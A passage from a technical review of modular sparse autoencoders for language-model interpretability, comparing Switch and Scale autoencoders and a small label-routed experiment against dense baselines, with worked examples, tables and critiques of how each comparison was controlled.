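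Another way to reduce this computation is to build each feature's score from a pair of shared components. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) do this in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, cutting the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance. They point out that a Switch autoencoder still scores every feature inside the expert it selects.

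### How the router selects and learns

Suppose there are *N* experts. Expert *i* has its own encoder matrix Eᵢ and decoder matrix Dᵢ, which cover *M*/*N* features, and the router is a matrix R with one row per expert. For an activation *x*, the Switch autoencoder computes

p = softmax(R(x − r))

x̂ = pⱼ × Dⱼ TopK(Eⱼ(x − c)) + c

where *j* is the expert with the highest probability in p, and r and c are learned offsets. The other experts do nothing, so all *k* active features come from expert *j*.

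The router gets its gradient through the factor pⱼ, as in a mixture-of-experts language model. Mudide and colleagues use a single expert per input, following *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021). Earlier work on language models had conjectured that a router must try at least two experts on each input to learn, but *Switch Transformers* showed that one is enough.

The toy dictionary from earlier, with features pointing right, up, left and down, shows both steps. Expert A holds right (1, 0) and down (0, −1), and expert B holds left (−1, 0) and up (0, 1). The router's row for A is (0.2, −0.2), its row for B is (−0.2, 0.2), the offsets are zero, *k* = 2, and negative scores count as zero. The activation (4, −3) gives A a router score of 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and B a score of −1.4, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. A's two features then score 4 and 3 and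 decode to (4, −3). Multiplying this by A's probability of 0.94 gives about (3.8, −2.8), a squared error of 0.08. A higher probability for A would reduce the error, so the gradient update raises that probability for activations like this one.

For the activation (4, 3), the router scores are 0.2 and −0.2, so the router selects A, with a probability of only 0.60. A's rightward feature scores 4, but the upward feature that is also needed to reconstruct the activation is in B, so the output is (2.4, 0). Selecting B would lose the rightward part instead, so no change to the router would fix this. The options are to move a feature, which would break some other pair, or to give A its own copy of "up".

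A router trained only to reduce reconstruction error may also send most activations to a few experts, which then improve faster than the rest and attract even more. To prevent this, the training loss includes a load-balancing term,

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where fᵢ is the fraction of the batch that goes to expert *i*, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With perfectly even routing, every f and P is 1/*N* and the term equals α. If two experts receive 75% and 25% of the activations, with average probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it rises to 2 × (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4) = 1.1 times α. The fractions fᵢ are counts and have no gradient, but each one weights the gradient of its Pᵢ, so training pushes down hardest on the busiest expert's probability.

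Mudide and colleagues set α to 3, while Fedus and colleagues used 0.01 for language models. The two values are not comparable because each is weighed against a different main loss. Balancing the load across experts mainly makes the computation efficient, but Mudide and colleagues found that the balancing term also improved reconstruction.

### Equal arithmetic, more features

The main experiments used the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Every autoencoder trained on about 820 million activations, and the number of active features ranged from 8 to 128. The dense baselines were ReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders.

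In the FLOP-matched comparison, each dense autoencoder had 24,576 features. The Switch autoencoders had two, four or eight experts with 24,576 features each, so the largest stored 196,608 features and computed an eighth of them for each activation. All three had lower squared error and higher loss recovered than every dense baseline across the range of L0, and both measures improved with more experts. Each Switch autoencoder also took under 20,000 training steps to reach the squared error that the dense TopK autoencoder had after 100,000.

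This comparison held L0, the training data, and the arithmetic and number of candidate features per activation equal, but the largest Switch autoencoder had eight times the width and parameter count of the dense one. Wider dictionaries reconstruct better at the same L0 even without a router, so part of the improvement, and possibly all of it, comes from the extra features. Routing makes it practical to use that many features, since a dense autoencoder of the same width would need about eight times the arithmetic to encode each activation.

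Gao and colleagues had already called comparing squared error across widths "not a fair comparison", because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. In their extreme case, an autoencoder with unlimited width could store a separate direction for every possible activation and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single active feature, but nobody would learn anything from it. A lower squared error at matched FLOPs is therefore weak evidence that the additional features are worth having.

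The fivefold gain in training speed has the same ambiguity. Mudide and colleagues note that larger language models also learn more from each token, which suggests that width could account for much of the gain. But Gao and colleagues found that wider dictionaries need more data to converge. For dense dictionaries trained on GPT-2, the number of tokens needed grows roughly as width to the power 0.6, so eight times the width needs about 3.5 times the data. If the same holds for Switch autoencoders, the largest one was further from its final error than the dense baseline when both stopped training, and a longer run would have increased its lead. However, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Redundancy* that a FLOP-matched Switch autoencoder did not beat dense TopK.

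### Equal width, less arithmetic

In the width-matched comparison, every autoencoder had 24,576 features. The Switch autoencoders divided theirs among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts. All four Switch autoencoders did worse than dense TopK on both measures, but several did better than the older dense designs, which scored every feature. The arithmetic in the table covers one forward pass with *k* = 32, including the router and the decoder.

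| Experts | Features in each | Multiplications per activation | Reduction from dense TopK | Older dense design it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,536 | 1.22 million | 16 times | Gated, on both measures |
| 32 | 768 | 0.64 million | 30 times | Gated, on loss recovered |
| 64 | 384 | 0.37 million | 51 times | ReLU, on both measures |
| 128 | 192 | 0.27 million | 70 times | ReLU, on loss recovered and, with one exception, squared error |

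Mudide and colleagues describe the reduction in computation with 128 experts as up to 128-fold, which is correct for the encoder alone. But the router then has 128 rows to multiply and the selected expert has only 192, so the router's share of the computation is no longer negligible. With *N* experts and *M* features, the number of rows to score is *N* + *M*/*N*, which is smallest when *N* is the square root of *M*, or about 157 experts for this dictionary. Wider dictionaries allow a much larger reduction. One with 16.8 million features could have 4,096 experts of 4,096 features each and score 8,192 rows per activation, about two thousand times fewer than a dense encoder.

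The Switch autoencoders did particularly well when L0 was low. Mudide and colleagues take this to mean that the few features that matter most for an activation tend to belong to the same cluster, so one expert can hold them all. A high L0 leaves TopK with fewer features to exclude. With 128 experts and 128 active features, the selected expert has to use two-thirds of its 192 features, whether or not they suit the activation.

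### Features that several experts relearn

Mudide and colleagues attribute much of the width-matched loss to duplicate features. Any division among experts separates some features that occur together, as in the earlier French contract example, so different experts learn their own copies of the same features.

Very common features make this worse. Gao and colleagues examined many dense autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the same layer that Mudide and colleagues used, and repeatedly found that the same few features were active most often. One is active on about 40% of tokens and grows stronger later in the text. Another is active on about 35% and grows weaker. A third, active on about 30%, marks the first token, and a fourth, active on about 20%, responds to repetitive sequences such as lists of dates. None of these features is tied to a subject that a router could confine to one expert.

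Mudide and colleagues counted a feature as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with another feature in the dictionary was above 0.9. In the Switch autoencoders, 5% to 10% of features were duplicates, with fewer at higher L0, while the dense TopK autoencoder had almost none. Copies of the four common features could account for some of the duplicates. If each of 128 experts had a copy of all four, there would be 512 copies, or about 2% of the dictionary.

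But a duplicate rate of 5% to 10% seems too low to explain the whole gap to dense TopK. At worst, duplicates reduce the number of distinct features by a tenth. In the JumpReLU measurements on Gemma 2 2B, making a dense dictionary sixteen times wider reduced squared error by about a fifth. At that rate, removing a tenth of the features would raise the error by less than 1%, although the rate for GPT-2 may differ. Duplicates were also most common at low L0, where the Switch autoencoders did best, which also suggests that duplicates don't explain the whole gap.

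Dividing the features among experts has other drawbacks that the duplicate count doesn't capture. A copy that an expert has adapted to its own inputs may have a similarity of only 0.8 with the original, which falls below the threshold. An expert may also lack a feature needed to reconstruct an activation, as A lacked "up" in the toy example, and this leaves no duplicate to count. Multiplying the output by pⱼ also shrinks the reconstruction when pⱼ is low. The encoder can compensate for the average shrinkage, but not for variation from one activation to the next. Measuring each effect would take separate controls, such as removing the factor pⱼ from the output of a trained Switch autoencoder.

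The division works better than these costs might suggest. The router cuts the space of activations into regions with flat boundaries, so it can group features that occur together only if they also lie near one another. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that they do, at least roughly. They took a dense dictionary of about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B and grouped the features by how often they occurred together, without using their directions. The groups were clustered in space far more than chance would produce. When they divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose.

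This supports a coarse division of features better than a fine one. Li and colleagues found the match between co-occurrence and geometry for large groups, and they counted two features as occurring together if both were active anywhere in the same 256 tokens. But a Switch autoencoder routes each token separately, and some of the features needed for a token, such as those for position in the text, are needed whatever the subject.

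Readers raised the same concern about common features when Mudide and colleagues first described the design in a July 2024 forum post. One reader suggested keeping one expert always active to hold these features, so that the others would not need copies. Mudide agreed that routing to a single expert forces redundancy and planned to try the idea.

### Interpretability, other sites and larger sizes

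Mudide and colleagues automatically tested whether the features had meanings a person could state. A language model writes a description of each feature from examples that activate it. A model then uses the description to predict whether the feature is active in other texts. The true-positive rate is the share of activating texts it identifies, and the true-negative rate is the share of the remaining texts it rejects.

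The FLOP-matched Switch features scored about the same as dense TopK features, so the extra features were no harder to describe. However, the test scores each feature separately and does not penalize duplicates. The width-matched Switch features had a higher true-positive rate than dense TopK features but a lower true-negative rate. This is hard to call an improvement, because a judge who answers "active" more often will raise the first rate and lower the second without understanding the features any better.

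Routing could also lower the true-negative rate directly. Suppose an expert's feature responds to French, but the router sends French contracts to a different expert. The description "French text" is then accurate for every input routed to the feature's expert, but it also predicts activity on French contracts, where the feature is never computed. In that case, the feature may be coherent, and the error comes from omitting the router from the description.

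Most of these results come from one layer of one small model. Mudide and colleagues also trained Switch autoencoders with eight experts and *k* = 64 at other layers of GPT-2 and on Gemma 2 2B. The design did worse on the outputs of attention and MLP layers than on the residual stream. This may be because a linear router cannot separate these outputs into regions as neatly, but the experiment did not test this. Success on the residual stream may not carry over to other sites.

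They also trained Switch and dense autoencoders at a range of sizes, and the gap between them narrowed as size increased. Differences measured at 24,576 features are therefore a poor guide to the differences at millions of features, the scale they intended the design for.

### Which comparison matters to whom

FLOP-matching shows which design reconstructs activations best for a given amount of arithmetic. This comparison is useful to a team that wants to cover as many of a large model's features as possible but lacks the compute for a dense dictionary of the necessary width. Such a team would choose a Switch autoencoder because it stores more features, so holding that number fixed would remove the benefit. The team still needs enough memory, because eight experts with 24,576 features each have about 302 million weights in total.

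Width-matching measures how much reconstruction quality a dictionary loses when its features are divided among separate experts. For anyone who pays by the feature, for example to have each one labelled, the dense TopK autoencoder is the better choice. The loss also matters to developers who want to run an autoencoder alongside a deployed model to monitor it. Mudide and colleagues expect that large companies may refuse to do this unless it costs very little, so a developer might accept a somewhat worse reconstruction that takes a fiftieth of the arithmetic.

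An inactive feature is harder to interpret in a Switch autoencoder than in a dense one, and neither comparison measures this. In a dense autoencoder, the feature's score was too low for it to be selected, but in a Switch autoencoder, its score may never have been computed because the router selected another expert. Before concluding that a concept is absent, a user therefore has to know which expert the router selected and whether that expert has its own version of the feature.

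Both comparisons count arithmetic, which can be a poor guide to training time. A reader of the forum post noticed that the released code appeared to score every expert's features and then discard all but the selected expert's. That would not affect the reconstruction results, but it would mean that the training runs did not save the computation. Another reader suspected that the main limit on speed might be moving data in and out of memory, which routing does not necessarily reduce. Mudide replied that wider dense autoencoders had taken substantially longer to train, which suggests that scoring does take time, and had begun work on a version that distributes the experts across processors. In the later experiment by Bistras and Johnson, a divided dictionary took 10 to 12% more processor time to train than its control, even though it scored only one-sixteenth as many features.

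## Opening several experts at once: the Scale autoencoder

A Switch autoencoder reconstructs each activation from the features of a single expert. Mudide and colleagues suggested that opening several experts might work better, though each additional expert requires more computation. Xu and colleagues tested this in November 2025 with the Scale autoencoder, which also adjusts each expert's encoder to keep its features from becoming too similar. It had the lowest reconstruction error in their comparison. However, the dense autoencoders they compared it with had only 768 features, and their Switch autoencoder did worse than the earlier results suggest.

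### One selection across the open experts

The router calculates a probability for every expert, as in a Switch autoencoder, but opens the *e* experts with the highest probabilities. The reconstruction is

x̂ = Σ pᵢ Dᵢ zᵢ + c, summed over the open experts

where zᵢ lists expert *i*'s coefficients. TopK makes one selection across all the open experts, so they have *k* active features between them. One expert may supply most of these and another none.

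In the earlier toy example, reconstructing the activation (4, 3) required the rightward feature in expert A and the upward feature in expert B. With only A open, the output was (2.4, 0), a squared error of 11.6. With both open and the same router probabilities, 0.60 and 0.40, the output is (2.4, 1.2) and the error falls to 5.8. Training can reduce the remaining error by enlarging the coefficients, which could not have recovered the upward component with only A open.

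Xu and colleagues give the example of the word "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges. A version with eight open experts drew its eight strongest features for this word from four of them. One expert supplied features for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Another supplied a feature for words ending in "s", and a third supplied two features for Apple, the company. The fourth supplied one feature, for which they could not identify a single meaning. A token's features can therefore cover grammar, meaning and spelling without each expert having its own features for all three.

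Opening two experts instead of one doubles the encoding computation unless the experts are smaller. The main Scale autoencoder has 64 experts of 384 features and opens two, while the Switch autoencoder in the comparison has 32 experts of 768 features and opens one. Both store 24,576 features and score 768 of them for each activation.

### Feature scaling

The other change, feature scaling, replaces each expert's encoder matrix E with

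Ê = Ē + s × (E − Ē)

where every row of Ē is the average of E's rows and *s* is a learned factor. If *s* is above 1, the rows move away from their average and become less alike.

Suppose an expert has the encoder rows (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.92. Their average is (1, 0). Multiplying each row's difference from that average by *s* = 3 gives (1, 0.6) and (1, −0.6), and the similarity falls to 0.47. For the activation (5, 1), the scores change from 5.2 and 4.8 to 5.6 and 4.4. Their order stays the same, so with fixed weights and a positive *s*, scaling cannot change which features a single open expert selects. Scaling can change the selection when several experts are open, because it may raise the top scores in one expert more than in another.

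The extra learned factor in scaling adds no capacity, because an ordinary encoder could learn any matrix Ê directly. Any benefit must therefore come from easier training. Xu and colleagues also say that scaling makes training more stable, particularly when many experts are open.

The paper describes the average as the low-frequency part of the encoder and the departures from it as the high-frequency part, by analogy with signal processing. It also tests two substitutes for the average. An identity matrix always gives a much higher error. A learned matrix does about as well as the average, so the paper keeps the average, which is simpler.

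### Lower error and fewer duplicates

Xu and colleagues trained their autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2, the layer used in the main Switch experiments. At L0 values from 32 to 128, the Scale autoencoder's squared error was 37% to 43% lower than that of the best baseline, a dense autoencoder. The Switch autoencoder did not beat dense TopK.

The paper's abstract instead reports an error 24% lower than that of existing modular autoencoders. If a dense autoencoder came second at L0 values from 32 to 128, the Scale autoencoder's error in that range must have been at least 37% lower than Switch's. The 24% figure must therefore include other settings, such as lower L0 values.

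The abstract also reports 99% less feature redundancy than existing modular autoencoders, using the same threshold for duplicates as the Switch experiments. If redundancy started at the 5% to 10% that Mudide and colleagues measured, a 99% reduction would leave about 12 to 25 duplicates among 24,576 features. However, the count may miss some overlap in meaning. Xu and colleagues judged the two Apple features in their example to represent the same concept, even though both were in the same expert.

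Removing duplicates probably explains little of the reduction in error, just as duplicates seemed too few to explain the Switch autoencoder's gap to dense TopK. The improvement more likely comes from being able to combine features from different experts.

### What the ablations isolate

Xu and colleagues varied the number of open experts from 1 to 16, out of 64. Opening two improved results substantially over opening one, while opening 16 led to a slight decline. Duplicates were also much rarer with two or more open experts.

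But this ablation also changes the number of candidate features. Each expert has 384 features, so opening two provides 768 candidates and opening sixteen provides 6,144. Some of the improvement from one expert to two could come from these extra candidates. The Switch autoencoder with 32 larger experts is a better control because it has the same width and number of candidates as the Scale autoencoder. However, its experts differ in size and it lacks feature scaling, so the comparison tests the whole design, not just the number of open experts.

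Feature scaling increased the loss recovered by an average of 4.1%. At an L0 of 16, it also cut the share of duplicate features by more than half. Scaling doesn't change the width or the number of candidates, so this ablation is better matched than the one on open experts.

Xu and colleagues also used 1,500 past-tense verbs to test whether the experts specialise. The router spread the verbs evenly across the experts when only one was open, but a small group of experts handled most of the verbs when several were open. The distribution was flatter with 16 open than with two, four or eight. This is partly unavoidable, because each verb then opens 16 different experts, so no expert can account for more than a sixteenth of the total.

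Another test measured the average number of active features that two verb tokens share. With several experts open, feature scaling reduced this overlap by about 6%, which Xu and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. The largest reductions were 31% with sixteen experts open and 25% with eight, both at an L0 of 2, where most of the open experts contribute no features.

Low overlap is weak evidence for feature scaling because it can result from either diversity or duplication. A direct count of duplicates is more informative. The autoencoders with one open expert already had little overlap, which Xu and colleagues attribute to redundancy, since similar tokens activated different copies of the same feature.

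### A baseline that is not overcomplete

Xu and colleagues gave the dense baselines about the same arithmetic per activation as the Scale autoencoder, which limited the baselines to 768 features. The table compares the budgets at *k* = 32 and includes a width-matched dense autoencoder, which Xu and colleagues did not train.

| Autoencoder | Stored features | Candidates per input | Weights | Multiplications per activation |
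|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, 64 experts of 384, two open | 24,576 | 768 | 37.8 million | 0.66 million |
| Switch, 32 experts of 768, one open | 24,576 | 768 | 37.8 million | 0.64 million |
| Dense TopK, as trained | 768 | 768 | 1.2 million | 0.61 million |
| Dense TopK, width-matched (not trained) | 24,576 | 24,576 | 37.7 million | 18.9 million |

GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, and the dense dictionary has no more features than that, so it is not overcomplete. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a dictionary of this size cannot give each of the network's features a separate direction. The average feature also has to be active on 4% of tokens at *k* = 32 and 17% at *k* = 128. In a dictionary of 24,576 features, these figures fall to 0.13% and 0.52%, so features can represent much more specific concepts.

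A dictionary that is too narrow also learns different features. *Feature Hedging* (2025) uses small simulations to show that an autoencoder with too few features merges correlated ones, because reconstructing several imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. For example, if "animal" and "dog" have separate directions and every dog is an animal, an autoencoder with a single feature learns a direction between "animal" and "animal plus dog". In the simulations, autoencoders with enough features learned the true directions. The narrow baselines may therefore have been at a disadvantage in interpretability as well as error.

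*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) lists the errors of the eight dense ReLU autoencoders from the earlier stitching experiments, trained on the same layer of GPT-2. These errors roughly indicate how much extra width could have helped.

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Reduction from 768 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
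| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 31% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 40% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 51% |

An ordinary dense dictionary with 6,144 features, a quarter of the Scale autoencoder's width, had 40% lower error than the one with 768. This reduction is as large as the Scale autoencoder's lead over its best baseline. Some of it comes from the larger dictionary's higher L0, but error still fell by 30% between 3,072 and 24,576 features, where L0 hardly changed. These are ReLU autoencoders, and the figures for TopK may differ, but width alone could plausibly account for the Scale autoencoder's whole lead over the dense baselines.

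The disadvantage of a narrow dictionary probably increases with L0. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of TopK autoencoders for GPT-4, with one part that falls as width increases and another that does not. By this formula, making a dictionary 32 times as wide removes 43% of the first part at *k* = 32 and 53% at *k* = 128. GPT-4 is a much larger model than GPT-2, so these percentages may not apply to GPT-2.

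Xu and colleagues' appendices cover the metrics, the "apples" example, alternatives to the average in feature scaling, and the overlap between tokens' active features, but they don't include a dense autoencoder of the same width either. The comparison therefore cannot measure how much reconstruction quality the Scale autoencoder loses by dividing its dictionary. It does show that the design makes good use of about 0.6 million multiplications per activation if the user can store 32 times as many weights as the dense baseline needs.

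### Two FLOP-matched results that disagree

Mudide and colleagues found that Switch autoencoders beat dense TopK autoencoders when both used the same amount of arithmetic, while Xu and colleagues found that the Switch autoencoders they trained did not. Both groups used layer 8 of GPT-2 and gave each expert as many features as the dense baseline. Mudide and colleagues used two, four or eight experts with 24,576 features each, and Xu and colleagues used 32 experts with 768 features each.

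These sizes should have favoured Switch in the later comparison, where it had 32 times as many features as the dense baseline. The largest Switch autoencoder in the earlier comparison had only eight times as many. Extra width also tends to help a small dictionary more than a large one. In the ReLU measurements, doubling a dictionary of 768 features reduced the error by 18%, with a small increase in L0, while doubling one of 24,576 reduced it by 9%.

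The width-matched Switch results also make the later finding surprising. Mudide and colleagues trained a Switch autoencoder with 32 experts of 768 features each, the same shape that Xu and colleagues used, and it recovered more of the loss than a Gated autoencoder with 24,576 features. An autoencoder that good should beat dense TopK with only 768 features. The large number of experts does not seem to be the problem either, because in a separate experiment at *k* = 32, Switch autoencoders with 8 and 64 experts often matched dense TopK's error while using about a tenth of the training compute.

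A difference in training is therefore a more likely explanation than the difference in size. Xu and colleagues' router may have failed to learn a useful way to divide activations among the experts. If a router assigns activations almost at random, each expert has to learn the same general-purpose dictionary of 768 features from a thirty-second of the data. The whole autoencoder then does little better than a dense one with 768 features, and may do worse. This would fit Xu and colleagues' findings that, with routing to one expert, features were similar across experts and the router spread past-tense verbs evenly.

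Poor routing can cancel out the benefit of extra width. When Bistras and Johnson scrambled which expert each part of their dictionary served, the dictionary explained less variance than a control that scored the same number of features but stored only one-sixteenth as many.

The router could end up in this state if the training run was too short or if the load-balancing term was strong enough to override the reconstruction error. Mudide and colleagues found that their results were not very sensitive to the weight on that term, so only a large difference in weight would be a plausible cause. If the Switch baseline was poorly trained, the reported reductions in error and redundancy relative to it overstate the benefit of opening several experts. Running the original Switch code and training a 768-feature dense TopK autoencoder on the same activations would test this.

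## Experts assigned by subject label, and a control with fewer features

A modular autoencoder can perform badly because its router fails to learn, even if dividing the dictionary is a good idea. Assigning each input to an expert by subject avoids that risk. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, did this in a very small experiment and compared the result with two undivided autoencoders. One had as many features as all the experts combined. The other, a capacity-matched control, had only as many as a single expert. Xu and colleagues had trained only the narrower kind of baseline. The capacity-matched control undermined one of the findings, but Luthra did not use it to test the main one.

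### Three autoencoders and 200 prompts

Luthra proposes that AI systems should perceive through specialised modules, as the brain's cortex does. The experiment tests one part of that proposal, whether dividing features by subject makes them more consistent. Luthra collected 200 short texts, 50 in each of four domains labelled vision, language, cross-modal and reasoning. For each text, Luthra took one activation from the language model Mistral-7B, consisting of the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream after layer 15 at the final token. The main Switch experiments used about four million times as many activations.

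Each of the four experts trained on the 50 prompts of one domain, while the undivided autoencoders trained on all 200. They all used ReLU and the same L1 penalty, and made 20 passes over their data.

| | One dictionary of 1,024 | Four experts of 256, by label | One dictionary of 256 (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored features | 1,024 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Candidate features per prompt | 1,024 | 256 | 256 |
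| Training prompts per dictionary | 200 | 50 | 200 |
| Features per training prompt | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Overlap within domains | 0.557 | 0.711 | not measured |
| Entropy | 3.23 | not reported | 2.70 |
| Squared error | 0.0026 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 |
| Domain-exclusive features | – | 6.2% (5.0% by chance) | – |

The experts' error was 19% higher than the wide dictionary's and 6% lower than the control's. However, Luthra measured these errors on the training prompts. A dictionary with five features per prompt could in principle store a separate direction for each prompt, in which case its error would not show how well it handles new text. Luthra acknowledges the risk of overfitting and recommends repeating the test with 200 to 500 prompts per domain, some of them held out.

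Luthra also regards the correct labels as an upper limit on what a learned router could achieve, but this holds only for a router trained to reproduce these four labels. A router trained on reconstruction error might learn a division that suits the activations better.

### Why fewer features lower entropy

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread. If the prompts in a domain use four features equally often, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If one feature accounts for half the uses, another for a quarter and the other two for an eighth each, the entropy is 1.75 bits. If all the prompts use the same feature, it is zero. Luthra takes low entropy as a sign that each domain relies on a small set of features.

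In the wide dictionary, the entropy was 3.23. Luthra shuffled the domain labels 100 times and got an average of 3.52, with a spread of 0.01. Prompts from the same domain therefore share more features than random groups of prompts do. But the wide dictionary isn't divided into experts, so this result describes Mistral's activations, not the experts.

The control had an entropy of 2.70, the lowest in the experiment, without any division by subject. To see how this can happen, suppose the vision prompts use four features equally often, for an entropy of 2 bits. A dictionary with half as many features might merge those four in pairs. The same prompts would then use two features equally often, and the entropy would fall to 1 bit with no change in how the prompts were grouped.

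Narrowing the dictionary lowered entropy by 0.53, more than the 0.29 difference between shuffled and real labels. If the 256-feature experts had also shown low entropy, their size alone could have explained the low entropy. Luthra concludes that capacity "partially" explains the entropy effect, but this goes further than the evidence supports, since no result in the experiment links lower entropy to modularity. The control also lacks a shuffled baseline of its own, so its entropy of 2.70 may have little to do with the domains.

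Luthra also tested specialisation by counting features that were active in only one domain. These made up 6.2% of features when prompts were assigned to experts by subject, and 5.0% (± 1.0, over ten runs) when prompts were assigned at random. This comparison changes only the assignment, so it is better matched than the one on entropy, and it shows almost no effect.

### What the overlap result holds equal

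The main result is about the Jaccard overlap between the sets of features that two prompts activate, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one prompt activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of six features, so the overlap is 0.33. Luthra averaged this overlap over pairs of prompts from the same domain.

The wide dictionary had about 25 active features per prompt. For two sets of that size, an overlap of 0.557 means they share about 18 features, and 0.711 means about 21. The overall gain was 15.4 percentage points, ranging from 3.8 for language to 25.4 for reasoning.

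Luthra writes that this gain occurs "even at matched capacity". This is true of stored features, because the wide dictionary has 1,024 and the four experts have 1,024 in total. But for each prompt, an expert has only a quarter as many candidate features as the wide dictionary. The control has as many candidate features per prompt as an expert. However, Luthra did not measure overlap in the control, according to a note to the results, so the gain is untested at equal features per prompt, the comparison that changed the interpretation of entropy.

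Higher overlap isn't always better, either. Xu and colleagues treated lower overlap as an improvement. An expert that activated the same features for all 50 of its prompts would get the maximum score of 1, but its features would differ between prompts only in the size of their coefficients.

### Chance overlap

Two random sets of features overlap more when the dictionary is small or when more features are active. Suppose each feature is active with probability *p* on one prompt and, independently, with probability *q* on another. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, prove that the expected overlap is

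pq / (p + q − pq)

The numerator is the probability that a feature is active on both prompts, and the denominator is the probability that it is active on at least one. If the two prompts have the same number of active features, the formula simplifies to *p*/(2 − *p*), where *p* is that number divided by the width.

| Width | Active features | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 25 | 0.012 |
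| 256 | 6 | 0.012 |
| 256 | 25 | 0.051 |
| 256 | 73 | 0.166 |
| 256 | 128 | 0.333 |

Chung and colleagues recommend subtracting the chance value from the measured one. If the experts also had 25 active features, this would reduce the gain from 15.4 points to 11.5. Chance alone would produce the whole gain if the experts had about 73 active features. Luthra does not report how many they had, and it could be well above 25. A ReLU autoencoder typically starts training with about half its features active, and the L1 penalty gradually switches most of them off. Each expert trained on a quarter of the data for the same number of passes, so the penalty had only about a quarter as many updates to take effect.

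The formula also assumes that all features are equally common. If 10 of the 25 active features respond to the final token of every prompt, whatever its subject, chance overlap is about 0.26 in the wide dictionary and 0.28 in an expert. Luthra does not report the overlap between prompts from different domains, which would show how much of the 0.557 comes from such features. The 2026 study *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* makes a similar but stricter comparison of the features active at a text's final token, using pairs of texts that differ in only one property, such as language or script.

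Other studies make their overlaps easier to interpret by fixing the number of features or stating the chance level. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) counts only the *k* strongest features of each text and repeats the measurement for several values of *k*. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) compares the 32 strongest features that different language models activate on the same text. It reports overlaps of about 0.60, against a chance level of about 0.001.

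### The missing runs

Measuring overlap in the existing 256-feature control would take the least work. If the overlap is near 0.711, the smaller dictionary would be enough to explain the gain. A much lower figure would be harder to interpret, because the control trained on four times as many prompts as each expert. An expert may use its features more consistently only because it trained on fewer prompts, with fewer updates.

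A random partition would solve this problem. Luthra could train four experts of 256 features on 50 prompts each, assigning the prompts at random instead of by domain, and then measure overlap between same-domain prompts that went to the same expert. These experts would match the original ones in stored features, candidates, amount of training data and updates. The only difference would be that each original expert's prompts share a subject. Luthra already used random assignment to test for exclusive features, and Bistras and Johnson's scrambled control uses the same principle.

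Another option is to equalise the training data directly, by giving each expert 200 prompts from its domain or training the control on only 50. Each version should be trained several times, because Luthra doesn't report how much the overlap gain varies across training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in one 131,000-feature dictionary recurred under a different random seed.

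Repeating the same prompts works less well than adding new ones. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained autoencoders on a fixed total of 128 million activations from Llama-3.1 8B but varied how many were distinct. With about 16,000 features, one million activations repeated 128 times gave an explained variance of 0.580 on new text, compared with 0.639 when no activations were repeated. In their longest runs, about 1,200 distinct activations per feature were enough to come close to the best result, so the number needed doubled each time the number of features doubled.

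Luthra's wide dictionary and experts had about 0.2 activations per feature, and the control had 0.8. The rule comes from much larger dictionaries and may not hold for 256 features. But if data requirements do rise in proportion to width, the experts were about as short of data as the wide dictionary, and the control was better supplied than either.

### Specialists at a larger scale

An expert assigned by label is an autoencoder trained on one subject. Several larger studies have compared such specialists with general autoencoders. Most make a single specialist as wide as the general autoencoder, so a collection of specialists would store several times as many features. Luthra instead held the total number of stored features equal between the two.

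Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, isolated the effect of the training text most clearly. They trained two ReLU autoencoders on activations from Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using chatbot conversations and the other using the Pile, a broad collection of text. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The table shows explained variance, with L0 in brackets.

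| Training text | Tested on conversations | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% (57) | 74.2% (71) |
| The Pile | 75.4% (75) | 80.8% (63) |

Each autoencoder did about six percentage points better on its own kind of text with fewer active features, so matching L0 would probably have widened the gaps. Each dataset had only one training run, but the result is hard to attribute to anything except the data.

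A modular autoencoder could use the first dictionary for conversations and the second for everything else. It would store 65,536 features and score 32,768 for each token. To find out whether the division helps, an experimenter would have to train undivided dictionaries of both sizes on the combined datasets, which Kissane and colleagues did not do.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024), an early study of specialist autoencoders, also tested a narrower specialist. In the main experiment, they started from a general autoencoder for Gemma-2b with 16,384 features. They trained it further on web text that a search system had selected for its similarity to physics papers, and trained the baseline further on general web text. Across a range of L0 values, the specialist did less damage to the model's predictions on physics text, both in research papers and in physics questions with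 a different format. Training repeatedly on the small physics sample that had guided the search improved results on the papers but worsened them on the questions, probably because the features had adapted to the papers' format.

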